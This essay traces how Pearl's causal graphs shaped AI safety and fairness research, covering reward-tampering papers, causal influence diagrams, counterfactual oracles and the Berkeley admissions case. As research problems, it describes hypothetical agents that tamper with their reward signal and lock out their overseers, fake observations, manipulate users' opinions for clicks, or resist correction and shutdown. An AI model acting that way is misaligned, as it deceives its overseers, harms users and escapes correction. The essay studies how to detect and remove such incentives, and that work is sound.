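Much of this discussion took place on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded. The post *Decision theory* used Pearl's networks to compare where an agent might perform the surgery, such as at a node for its inner workings or a node for the output of its algorithm. In another exchange, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, one participant asked another whether he had studied Pearl's work on causal graphs, and told him he could catch up quickly. Participants were evidently expected to know Pearl's work.

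In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote introductory posts on causal models. *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models* uses an invented survey of 422,742 people that records whether each one is overweight, exercises and uses Reddit. Of those who exercise, 10% are overweight, compared with 28% of those who don't. The Reddit data suggest that this isn't because exercise keeps weight down. People who exercise also use Reddit less. If exercise reduced both weight and Reddit use, overweight people would use Reddit more than others, but about 14% of each group use it. Among people who exercise, however, only 6% of those who are overweight use Reddit, compared with 12% of the rest.

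This is the pattern of a collider. Weight and Reddit use are independent until one conditions on exercise, so the arrows must run into exercise. The post concludes that being overweight and using the internet both cause people to exercise less. That is a little too strong, because a hidden common cause of weight and exercise would produce the same pattern. The data are still evidence against exercise affecting weight, as long as different effects don't cancel out.

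The post credits the method to Pearl, Peter Spirtes, Thomas Verma and others, and recommends *Causality* as the standard book. Anyone who came to AI safety through LessWrong could have learned d-separation there four years before the first "What If?" workshop.

### From one decision to a sequence

Everitt, Leike and Hutter then took a more conventional academic approach in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), asking what these two older theories recommend to an agent that acts many times and learns. Computer scientists usually treat an agent as separate from its environment, which is reasonable for a chess program. But a robot that has to maintain or repair itself is part of its environment, and so is a program whose source code others can read. Such an agent's actions may be evidence about the world as well as a way to change it.

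Their basic graph has three nodes. A hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and what the agent then perceives, e, and the action also influences e. The two theories predict e as follows:

- Evidential: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(s | a) · P(e | s, a)
- Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(e | s, a)

The second line is the adjustment formula from the drug example, with the hidden state in place of severity. The formulas differ only in whether the action changes the agent's beliefs about the hidden state.

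Evidential decision theory splits into two versions when an agent takes several actions in sequence. Suppose a parasite makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent may later meet a kitten, which it would enjoy petting, but first it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. One version of the evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. It plans not to pet the kitten, takes this as a sign that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. The other treats only its next action as evidence, so it sees the doctor but still won't pet the kitten. A causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

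Everitt and colleagues proved that causal decision theory doesn't split in this way. An intervention on the action removes the hidden state's influence on it, so the agent learns nothing about that state from either its next action or its whole plan.

In another of the paper's examples, a player in Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 for a contract that charges them $2,000 if they take both boxes. A causal agent will sign if it can do so before the prediction. The contract makes taking both boxes $1,000 worse than taking one, so the predictor fills box B and the agent leaves with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. An evidential agent takes only box B anyway and has no use for the contract. Causal agents therefore do badly in Newcomb's problem, while evidential agents do badly in the kitten example. The paper concluded that neither theory is the final answer and that nobody had yet fully formalised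 timeless decision theory.

This paper is the best evidence of a link between the LessWrong discussions and later work on causal graphs in AI safety. It cites Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, began at a MIRI-sponsored workshop in Canberra, and thanks Soares for feedback. But it takes its definition of the do-operator directly from *Causality* and its version of causal decision theory from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. MIRI's circle clearly helped to supply the problem, but the paper doesn't show whether the circle also introduced the three researchers to Pearl.

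### Agents that corrupt their own reward

In 2018 Tom Everitt finished a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, and in June of that year he and Marcus Hutter released a long report on related questions. In both he used causal graphs to study how a capable reinforcement learning agent might find that the easiest way to get more reward is to interfere with the reward itself.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes a hypothetical program that looks after a computer system. The program finds that a number stored in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It sets the number far above its normal range, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can change the number back.

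Their method was to draw a causal graph of how the agent gets its reward and look for arrows that the designers didn't intend. The designers want the agent's actions to influence the state of the world. The agent observes that state, and a reward function turns the observations into a reward. But the actions may also influence three later points in this process directly:

- the observations, as when a surveillance program paid for low crime figures disables its cameras;
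- the reward function, as when an agent writes its own software update;
- the reward signal, as in the story of the encrypted computer.

The graph also helps in finding remedies. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive, r_k, and tries to maximise their sum, Σ γ^k · r_k, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Everitt and Hutter considered an agent that instead predicts its future actions and observations and scores them with the reward function it has now, R_t:

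Σ γ^k · R_t(actions and observations up to time k).

This agent gains nothing by tampering with later reward signals or later reward functions, because neither appears in the sum. The remedy therefore removes the incentive for two of the three kinds of tampering, but the agent can still gain by faking its observations.

They also used Pearl's do-operator to describe how an agent thinks about its own future. Let π be a plan that says what to do in every situation. An agent could evaluate do(π_t = π), which means adopting the plan now while allowing that something may change it later, or do(π_t = π_{t+1} = … = π), which means following the plan forever. An agent that evaluates plans the second way ignores the risk that its actions will alter its own goals, so it has no reason to avoid altering them. The first way does give it a reason, which helps prevent accidents but is a drawback if people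 later want to correct the agent's goals.

The graphs showed which routes existed, but Everitt and Hutter needed separate theorems to establish which ones an agent would want to use. They thanked Pedro Ortega of DeepMind for "invaluable help with the causal graphs" and for suggesting that they develop an abstract method. Everitt and Ortega developed such a method together the following year.

### Causal influence diagrams

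*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, February 2019) set out a way to work out an agent's incentives from a graph. All four authors were at DeepMind.

Safety researchers at DeepMind adapted influence diagrams, a tool from decision analysis. Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the diagrams in work published in 1984, as a way to lay out a choice, the information available and what is at stake. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to games with several players in 2003. The DeepMind researchers took d-separation and the definition of an intervention from Pearl. In a September 2019 version of their paper, they remarked that his treatment of causality had "by now largely become standard".

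Their running example is a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat to be as fit as possible. The right number depends on how active the person is. The program can't observe this, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance, which is the step count multiplied by a constant.

An agent has an observation incentive for a variable if observing it before the decision would increase the highest expected utility the agent can achieve. The definition covers only variables that the decision doesn't influence. By the d-separation criterion, a diagram allows an observation incentive for a variable if and only if an open path connects it to some utility that the decision influences, with the decision and everything else the agent observes held fixed. For example, an open path runs from the step count back to physical activity and on to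 fitness. The path from the distance estimate is blocked because it goes through the step count, which the program already knows.

An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could do better by also controlling that variable. Finding these takes two steps.

1. Delete every arrow that carries a useless observation into the decision, such as the one from the distance estimate.
2. Look for a chain of arrows from the variable to a utility. The diagram allows an intervention incentive if and only if there is one.

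The chain may pass through the decision. Better tracker software would not by itself make anyone fitter, but it would improve the step count and therefore the recommendation. The table applies both criteria to this example and some variations.

| Variable | Would observing it help? | Would controlling it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | Yes | Yes, it affects fitness |
| Step count | Yes | Yes, as better information |
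| Tracker software | Yes | Yes, as better information |
| Estimated walking distance | No | No |
| Dirty gym clothes | Yes | No |
| Skill of the tracker's designer, if the software is known | No | Yes, as better information |

The last two rows show that one incentive can exist without the other. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise, but dirtying them in some other way would not make anyone fitter. The designer's skill gives the program no useful information beyond what the software itself provides, although a better designer would have produced a better tracker.

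Earlier researchers, who mainly wanted to simplify calculations, had proved half of the first criterion, that an agent loses nothing by ignoring a variable that fails it. Everitt and colleagues proved the other half, that for any variable that passes, some set of probabilities makes it worth observing. They applied the first criterion to a well-known case of possible discrimination in university admissions and the second to a safety problem.

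### A system that answers questions

Some safety researchers have hoped that a system that only answers questions would be safer than one that acts in the world. Suppose people ask such a system whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, and it earns a reward of 1 if its answer proves correct and −1 if not. Investors react to the answer, so the diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world. It has another from the state of the world to the reward. The second arrow is enough for an intervention incentive, because the system would earn more reward if it could make the world match its answer, and the first arrow gives it a way to do so.

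Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company has a 30% chance of failing if the system predicts survival, but a 90% chance if it predicts bankruptcy, because lenders panic. If the system gains 1 point for a correct prediction and loses 1 for a wrong one, predicting survival scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and predicting bankruptcy scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A system rewarded only for accuracy would therefore do best by predicting bankruptcy, and could cause the company to fail without any aim of harming it.

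In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, proposed a remedy called a counterfactual oracle. After someone submits a question, the toss of a suitably biased coin determines what happens next.

- *Read mode.* People read the answer, and the system gets a reward of 0 whatever it said. This cuts the arrows into the reward, so the system has no incentive to influence the world.
- *Reward mode.* Nobody reads the answer. A machine waits a week, compares the answer with what happened, and pays the reward. This cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. The system would still benefit from influencing the world, but it has no means of doing so.

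In the bankruptcy example, suppose the company's chance of failing is also 30% when nobody hears a prediction. In reward mode, predicting survival then earns 0.4 and predicting bankruptcy earns −0.4. In read mode, the answer makes no difference to the reward, so the system's best answer is now survival. But its answers describe what would happen if nobody heard them, so a forecast of next week's share price may turn out wrong if people read it and trade on it.

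Armstrong had worked this out without an influence diagram, and the 2019 paper presents the result as a neat way to recover earlier findings. The same two criteria have the advantage of applying to other problems. Before this, researchers had usually built a new mathematical model, or relied on philosophical argument, for each kind of incentive that worried them.

### What the method assumes

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their criteria are useful only if someone knows the right diagram, and that they had no systematic procedure for drawing one. They suggested that people can often guess the rough structure of a situation even when they don't know the probabilities, and that the analysis is easy enough to repeat for several candidate diagrams. This helps when researchers are unsure about one or two arrows, but it helps less when an agent finds a route its designers never thought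 of, which is the case safety researchers fear most.

They also assumed a perfectly rational agent. They admitted that this is almost never realistic, but argued that agents approach perfect rationality as they become more intelligent. A real system might miss an opportunity that the diagram shows, or act on a false belief that the diagram doesn't include. The criteria can also overstate incentives, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible, although the absence of a path does rule one out.

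Another limit of influence diagrams is that they in effect assume agents follow causal decision theory, which Yudkowsky had wanted to replace. They assume this because no information flows backwards from a decision to its causes. An agent that takes only box B in Newcomb's problem doesn't reason like that. Everitt and colleagues cited the 2015 paper on sequences of decisions for this point. The February version of their paper does not cite *Timeless Decision Theory* itself, so Yudkowsky's ideas reached DeepMind through Everitt's earlier work.

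### The later programme

In August 2019 Everitt and Hutter replaced their 2018 report with a new paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They analysed whether a human user can keep an arbitrarily intelligent agent under control, now using causal influence diagrams instead of plain causal graphs. Around the same time, DeepMind researchers also drew diagrams of the main proposals for safe advanced AI so that their assumptions were easier to compare.

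In 2020 and 2021 Everitt, Ryan Carey and others rebuilt the theory on structural causal models. This let them use counterfactuals to define separate incentives that the earlier version had treated as one. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it benefits from its decision's influence on that variable. The graphical test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility.

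The question-answering system shows why the change was useful. Under the 2019 criterion, the system in reward mode still has an intervention incentive on the state of the world, because it would gain from controlling that state. Under the newer test, it has no instrumental control incentive, because no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The newer test is usually more relevant to safety because it separates what an agent might try to do from what would merely be convenient for it. The same work introduced response incentives, which are more relevant to fairness.

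The new theory still dealt with only a single decision. Choosing a whole plan can count as one decision, but the theory left out agents that make several decisions with different information. About two years after the first papers, Everitt, Carey and colleagues summarized their progress in a post on LessWrong. They were particularly concerned that training might give agents incentives to avoid correction, manipulate users or interfere with their own learning.

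Later work on AI systems avoiding correction used "shutdown games", in which a human overseer can order a system to stop. The system is guaranteed not to harm the overseer if it obeys the order, it is cautious, and the overseer is vigilant. This result breaks safe shutdown into parts that researchers can study separately, but it doesn't show how to build a system that is obedient and cautious.

The programme also became more ambitious. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a later series of posts, presents causality as the basis for understanding agency, incentives, generalisation, fairness and an agent's willingness to accept correction.

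The 2019 method required a researcher to supply a diagram in order to work out what an agent had reason to do. In 2024 and 2025, Everitt, Jonathan Richens and their colleagues proved theorems that work in the opposite direction, recovering a model of the agent's environment from its decisions. This could in principle help to provide the diagram that the 2019 method requires.

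## Did fairness and safety researchers influence each other?

Fairness and safety researchers seem to have taken up causal graphs separately, mostly from the same works by Judea Pearl. They borrowed directly from each other later, and safety researchers did most of the borrowing. In February 2019 Tom Everitt and three colleagues at DeepMind published their first paper on agents' incentives, and one of its two applications was a well-known case of possible sex discrimination. By 2020 Everitt and others had proved a theorem about counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a prediction about a person be the same as it would have been if that person had belonged to a different group.

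Similar methods are weak evidence of influence, because two papers that both cut the arrows into a variable may rely on the same textbook. A citation is better evidence, although authors sometimes add one after finishing the work. The evidence is stronger still if a theorem in one field uses a definition from the other, or if people from the two fields thank each other or write together. Dates can also rule out a direction of influence. Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter wrote about causal decision theory in June 2015, 21 months before *Counterfactual Fairness*, so Everitt can't have first learned about Pearl's methods from that paper.

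### Who cited whom

The table compares three fairness papers from 2017 with three papers on incentives. The first incentives paper is the one from February 2019. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) revised its definitions, and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combined the two earlier papers.

| Paper | Sources on causality include | Causal work on fairness it cites | Safety research it cites |
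|---|---|---|---|
| Kusner and colleagues, 2017 | Pearl, Dawid | Kilbertus; Nabi and Shpitser; DeDeo | None |
| Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017 | Pearl | Kusner; Nabi and Shpitser; Zhang and Wu's group | None in its account of related work |
| Nabi and Shpitser, 2017 | Pearl, Robins and Greenland | Zhang and Wu's group, as the closest earlier work | None in its account of earlier approaches |
| Everitt and colleagues, February 2019 | Pearl, Dawid | Chiappa | Many papers |
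| Carey and colleagues, 2020 | Pearl, Dawid, Robins and Greenland | Kusner; Kilbertus; Chiappa | Many papers |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Pearl, Dawid | Kusner; Kilbertus; Nabi and Shpitser; Zhang and Wu's group | Many papers |

All six papers cite Pearl. None of the fairness papers appears to have drawn on safety research, although Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* had been available since 2010. The causal work in safety at the time was about how agents should choose, so someone writing about loans or hiring had little reason to look at it.

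Each safety paper cites more fairness research than the one before. In February 2019, Everitt and his colleagues cited only one causal work on fairness apart from Pearl's book, a paper by Silvia Chiappa, who also worked at DeepMind. They thanked her for discussions or for reading drafts. They did not cite Kusner, Kilbertus, Nabi and Shpitser, or Zhang and Bareinboim. The 2020 paper cites Kusner and Kilbertus, and the 2021 paper cites Nabi and Shpitser. It looks as though the safety researchers built their method first and then got to know the fairness literature, probably with Chiappa's help.

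Carey and colleagues also cited a 2019 paper by John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, who was one of Kilbertus's co-authors. They argued that nobody can work out people's incentives without making causal assumptions. Their subject, how people adapt their behaviour to a classifier that judges them, was another that interested both fields.

Both fairness and safety researchers also cited the statistician Philip Dawid, but for different reasons. Kusner and colleagues cited his objections to counterfactuals. The safety researchers used his 2002 work on giving influence diagrams a causal meaning, and in 2021 they credited him with the original version of their model. Causal inference was a small field, so the two groups could easily have cited the same people without reading each other's work.

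Papers outside safety research also cited causal fairness papers. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020), which is about explaining what classifiers do, cites two fairness papers by Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim. Showing that fairness research changed safety research therefore requires looking at how safety researchers used it.

### The Berkeley admissions case

In 1975 Peter Bickel and two colleagues published a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted about 44% of the men who applied and about 35% of the women. But women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. After adjusting for department, the researchers found that women were slightly more likely than men to be admitted.

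An invented university with two departments shows how this can happen.

| | Men who applied | Of these, admitted | Women who applied | Of these, admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 75 | 45 (60%) | 25 | 16 (64%) |
| Department B | 25 | 5 (20%) | 75 | 18 (24%) |
| Both | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 34 (34%) |

This is Simpson's paradox, as in the drug example, but with a different causal graph. Severity was a confounder because it influenced who took the drug. Here, sex influences which department people choose, and that choice influences whether they get in, so department choice is a step on one of the paths from sex to admission. If nothing confounds sex and admission, the raw gap of 16 points is the effect of sex, and the question is how much of that effect counts as discrimination.

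Mediation analysis splits the gap into two parts. Write Y for admission and M for the department chosen, with a for being a man and a′ for being a woman. In the notation that Nabi and Shpitser use, E stands for an average and Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome for someone whom the university treats as a man but who chose a department as a woman. Then

direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a′))].

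If women kept their choices of department but were admitted at the men's rates, the university would admit 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of them. The direct effect of being a man is therefore 30 − 34 = −4 points, a small disadvantage. The indirect effect, through the choice of department, is 50 − 30 = 20 points, and the two effects add up to the gap of 16 points. This calculation assumes that nothing else influences both the choice of department and admission, which might be false if, say, people with more mathematical training choose different departments and are also more likely to be admitted.

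In *Causality*, Pearl argued that the university in the Berkeley case was not discriminating against women, since sex influenced admission through the choice of department. In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues took the case from that discussion. In their terms, department choice is a "resolving" variable, one through which sex may legitimately influence the decision. They defined "unresolved discrimination" as a chain of arrows from the protected attribute to the decision that no resolving variable interrupts.

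They called this the sceptic's viewpoint, because it treats every path from sex to the decision as a problem unless somebody has justified it. Their test for proxies takes a more benevolent viewpoint, in which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a person's name. The same graph can therefore pass one test and fail the other, depending on which variables someone has labelled as proxies and which as justifying a path.

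In Chiappa's method, someone labels each whole causal path from the sensitive attribute to the decision as fair or unfair, and only influence along the unfair paths counts against the decision. Everitt and colleagues used the Berkeley case to show how much the verdict depends on the labels. The path through department choice would be fair if the university only wanted to give each department the right number of students, but unfair if it deliberately lowered admission rates in the departments women preferred in order to keep women out.

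They proposed instead drawing a causal influence diagram, which also shows what the university is trying to achieve. They compared two universities that both want good students and see only the applicant's choice of department. The first also wants to fill each department correctly, while the second secretly wants to admit fewer women. An ordinary causal graph can't distinguish the two because the causal path from sex to admission is identical at both.

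The researchers used the diagrams to tell the two universities apart by checking whether each has an observation incentive for sex, meaning that it could do better if it knew the applicant's sex. Once the first university knows which department an applicant has chosen, knowing their sex as well wouldn't help it meet its goals. The second university cares about sex itself, and the choice of department is only a clue to it. By the d-separation test, sex has an open path to the second university's goals but not to the first's. The second university may therefore be using department choice as a proxy for sex, and may be guilty of disparate treatment.

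Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders often cannot tell what a university wants and compared this to the difficulty of labelling paths correctly. They thought their method would work better for machine learning, because the people who train a system know what it is optimising and what information it has.

Knowing the objective doesn't always help, though. Suppose someone trains a program to copy the second university's past decisions. If those decisions depended only on department choice, an applicant's sex wouldn't help the program copy them, so the program would pass the test. It would still reject applicants to the departments that women prefer, because the training data reflects the university's bad motive even though the program's objective doesn't include it.

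The case is evidence of both a common source and direct borrowing. Kilbertus and colleagues and the DeepMind group both relied on Pearl's discussion of Berkeley, and the DeepMind group did not cite Kilbertus and colleagues. But the DeepMind group took the idea of fair and unfair paths from Chiappa, with credit, and presented their own method as an alternative to Chiappa's. They got a problem to work on and a competing answer to improve on from fairness research, while observation incentives came from older work on the value of information.

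### When a task rewards unfairness

The link became much closer in 2020, when Carey and colleagues introduced response incentives. They thought the 2019 definitions exaggerated what drives an agent's behaviour by including things the agent could not do. Under those definitions, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the instruments are broken beyond repair.

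There is a response incentive on a variable X if every optimal way for an agent to make its decision responds to X, so an agent that ignores X does worse than it could. Let D be the decision and D_x the decision the agent would have made if someone had set X to x. The agent responds to X if D_x differs from D for some value x and some set of background circumstances.

In the 2021 version, the test on a diagram has two steps.

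1. Delete every arrow into the decision from an observation that is useless given the others.
2. Look for a chain of arrows from X to the decision. The diagram allows a response incentive on X if and only if there is one.

Everitt and colleagues state the connection with fairness as a theorem. For a sensitive attribute A, such as race, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to A if and only if there is a response incentive on A. The 2020 paper states the same result in negated form, that some optimal policy is counterfactually fair if and only if there is no such incentive.

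The theorem extends counterfactual fairness from a property of one predictor to a property of a task. Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence. A chain of arrows from race to the prediction therefore makes unfairness possible, and if there is also a response incentive, training for accuracy rewards that unfairness.

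In the 2021 paper's example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their sex and the high school they attended. Race influences which school people attend, and the quality of the school influences their grades. Sex has no effect on grades. To use invented numbers, suppose half the applicants come from a school whose students later average 70 and half from one whose students average 60. The most accurate program predicts 70 for the first group and 60 for the second. If an applicant from the weaker school would have gone to the stronger one had she been of a different race, her race lowers her prediction by 10 points. The program is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though race is not one of its inputs.

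The model could also be unfair with respect to sex, which, unlike race, is one of its inputs, but using sex would not improve its predictions, so the task creates no incentive for that unfairness. Leaving out the school removes the incentive to be unfair with respect to race. The best prediction is then 65 for everyone, which is counterfactually fair but five points further from each school's average, so the mean squared error rises by 25.

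The theorem therefore shows when counterfactual fairness must reduce accuracy. It fits what Kusner and colleagues found when they predicted law students' first-year marks using a causal model in which race and sex influenced all the other information about the student.

| What the prediction used | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Test scores, earlier grades, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Test scores and earlier grades only | 0.894 |
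| The part of the scores and grades that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |
| An estimate of the student's "knowledge" | 0.929 |

Only the last two predictors are counterfactually fair according to their model, and they have the largest errors. Kusner and his co-authors had reported this loss of accuracy as an experimental result. The later theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable under such a model, as long as the scores and grades help to predict the marks.

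Removing the school from the university's program still leaves a risk. Race is now worth knowing because it gives a hint about the school, and if someone later adds information correlated with race, the program may start to use that information. An observation incentive can reveal this risk in advance, so the two kinds of incentive are useful at different stages of a design.

### Two tests that disagree

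The two tests sometimes give opposite answers about the same attribute. Carey and colleagues imagined a program that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Age affects accidents but isn't an input to the program. Race affects where people live, which affects how many accidents are recorded but not how many happen. Marital status is irrelevant.

| Attribute | Could the prediction be counterfactually unfair? | Is there a response incentive? | Is there an observation incentive? |
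|---|---|---|---|
| Age | No | No | Yes |
| Race | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marital status | Yes | No | No |

The program has no observation incentive for race because race would add no useful information beyond the address. But it still responds to race, since a driver of a different race might have lived somewhere else. The paper suggests combining the tests, so that a task encourages unfairness only if the same attribute has both incentives. Under the combined test, this task does not encourage unfairness.

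That verdict seems wrong for the example. Drivers of one race would get higher risk scores than equally safe drivers of another, only because more of the accidents in their neighbourhoods are recorded. The combined test passes the program because the program doesn't try to infer anyone's race. Many people would care more about the unequal scores than about what the program was trying to infer.

A better argument for a more lenient standard than counterfactual fairness is that an insurer might be entitled to use people's addresses if they reliably predicted real risk, even though race influences where people live. Carey and colleagues cited Kilbertus for this criticism and described Chiappa's labelled paths as a refinement. Extending response incentives to distinguish fair paths from unfair ones would have combined the two lines of work, but both the 2020 and 2021 papers left this for later.

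Safety researchers often want a system to have a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to a particular change. For example, they want a system to stop when somebody presses its shutdown button. In fairness research, the same incentive is a warning sign. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that both fields need to know which changes an optimal policy responds to, citing *Counterfactual Fairness* alongside a paper on off-switches.

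This is the strongest evidence that fairness research influenced safety research, since a definition from fairness research appears in a safety theorem. It is less clear that fairness inspired the concept, because the 2020 paper justifies changing the definitions with the argument about chess programs and pilots, which has nothing to do with discrimination.

### The same counterfactual, used differently

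The companion idea, called a control incentive in the 2020 paper and an instrumental control incentive in the 2021 paper, looks even more like fairness research. It concerns what an agent gains by influencing a particular variable, and it uses the same nested counterfactual that separated the direct and indirect effects of sex on admission at Berkeley.

Both papers use the example of a program that chooses posts for a social media user to maximize clicks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised the worry that it may be easier for such a program to change people than to please them. Suppose a user normally clicks on 10 posts, whether they are calm or angry, but a week of angry posts makes the user angrier, and an angry user clicks on 14 angry posts. The program then gets the most clicks by showing angry posts.

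If a user saw the angry posts but held the opinions they would have had after a week of calm ones, they would click 10 times. The loss of four clicks comes entirely from the change in opinions, so the program has an incentive to control the user's opinions. In symbols, with U for clicks, O for opinions and d for the decision to show calm posts, the average of U_{O_d} differs from the average of U.

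The proposed remedy is to reward the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The program then gets no reward for changing those opinions. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If its training data come from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, the same incentive could return through the predictions. To avoid this, Carey and his co-authors suggested, for instance, training the model on data from people who had each seen only one post.

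Both fields compare an outcome with what it would have been if one step in the causal chain had taken a different value. In the Berkeley example, the direct effect matters most because it leaves out the influence of people's own choices. In the social media example, the indirect effect matters because the designers want to know what the program gains by influencing the user's opinions.

The citations suggest that the safety researchers drew on the same earlier work as the papers on discrimination, rather than on those papers themselves. Carey and colleagues noted that their definition corresponds to an indirect effect and credited Robins and Greenland's 1992 paper and a 2001 paper by Pearl. Nabi and Shpitser had already cited both in their work on discrimination.

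### From safety to fairness

There is much less evidence that safety research influenced fairness research. The incentive papers came too late to affect the fairness papers of 2017. In 2021 Everitt and colleagues listed several projects that had used causal influence diagrams. These dealt with learning people's values, letting people interrupt an agent, making agents cautious, comparing designs for advanced AI, and tampering with rewards, all of which are safety topics. Everitt and colleagues presented their method as useful for fairness too, so they would have had good reason to mention any use of it by fairness researchers.

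Bareinboim's group independently reached one of the same results. In 2019 the DeepMind researchers had proved the half of the test for observation incentives that earlier work had left open. Bareinboim published the same result in two 2020 papers, one with Junzhe Zhang and Daniel Kumor on imitation learning and the other with Sanghack Lee on choosing where to intervene. Neither paper was about fairness, though Bareinboim and Zhang had already written *Fairness in Decision-Making*.

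Everitt and colleagues described the discovery as independent. Their description is believable because they had published first and could have hinted otherwise. It suggests that people trained in Pearl's methods could reach the same theorem while working on different problems, without following each other's work.

Two years after those papers, fairness and safety researchers wrote one together. In 2022, Carolyn Ashurst, Ryan Carey, Chiappa and Everitt asked when a model can make unfair predictions even though the labels it learned from are fair. The insurer in *Counterfactual Fairness* that charges extra for red cars is a simple example. The joint paper used the earlier papers' approach to studying incentives, looking for conditions in the causal diagram under which training would encourage such predictions. A method from safety research did therefore contribute to work on fairness, though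 two of the people who had developed it helped write the paper. Everitt and Carey had thanked both Ashurst and Chiappa for feedback the year before.

### People who knew both fields

Chiappa is the most important link between the two groups. Her name appears in the acknowledgements of all three incentive papers, two of them cite her work, and she co-wrote the joint paper. She and DeepMind's safety researchers were colleagues, which probably mattered more than any conference. The NeurIPS causality workshops brought fairness researchers together with people in causal inference but attracted hardly anyone from safety.

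Ilya Shpitser, Pearl's former student, knew people in both fields. He wrote on LessWrong and spoke about Newcomb's problem at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on risks from AI. But *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, which he wrote with Nabi, includes no safety research in its discussion of earlier approaches, and the DeepMind researchers did not cite it in February 2019. His connections don't seem to have led either field to use the other's work at that stage.

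Jonathan Richens worked on medical diagnosis, and spoke about it at the 2019 NeurIPS workshop, before he and Everitt proved their theorem about robust agents. His move shows that safety researchers could recruit people with the right training from outside fairness research.
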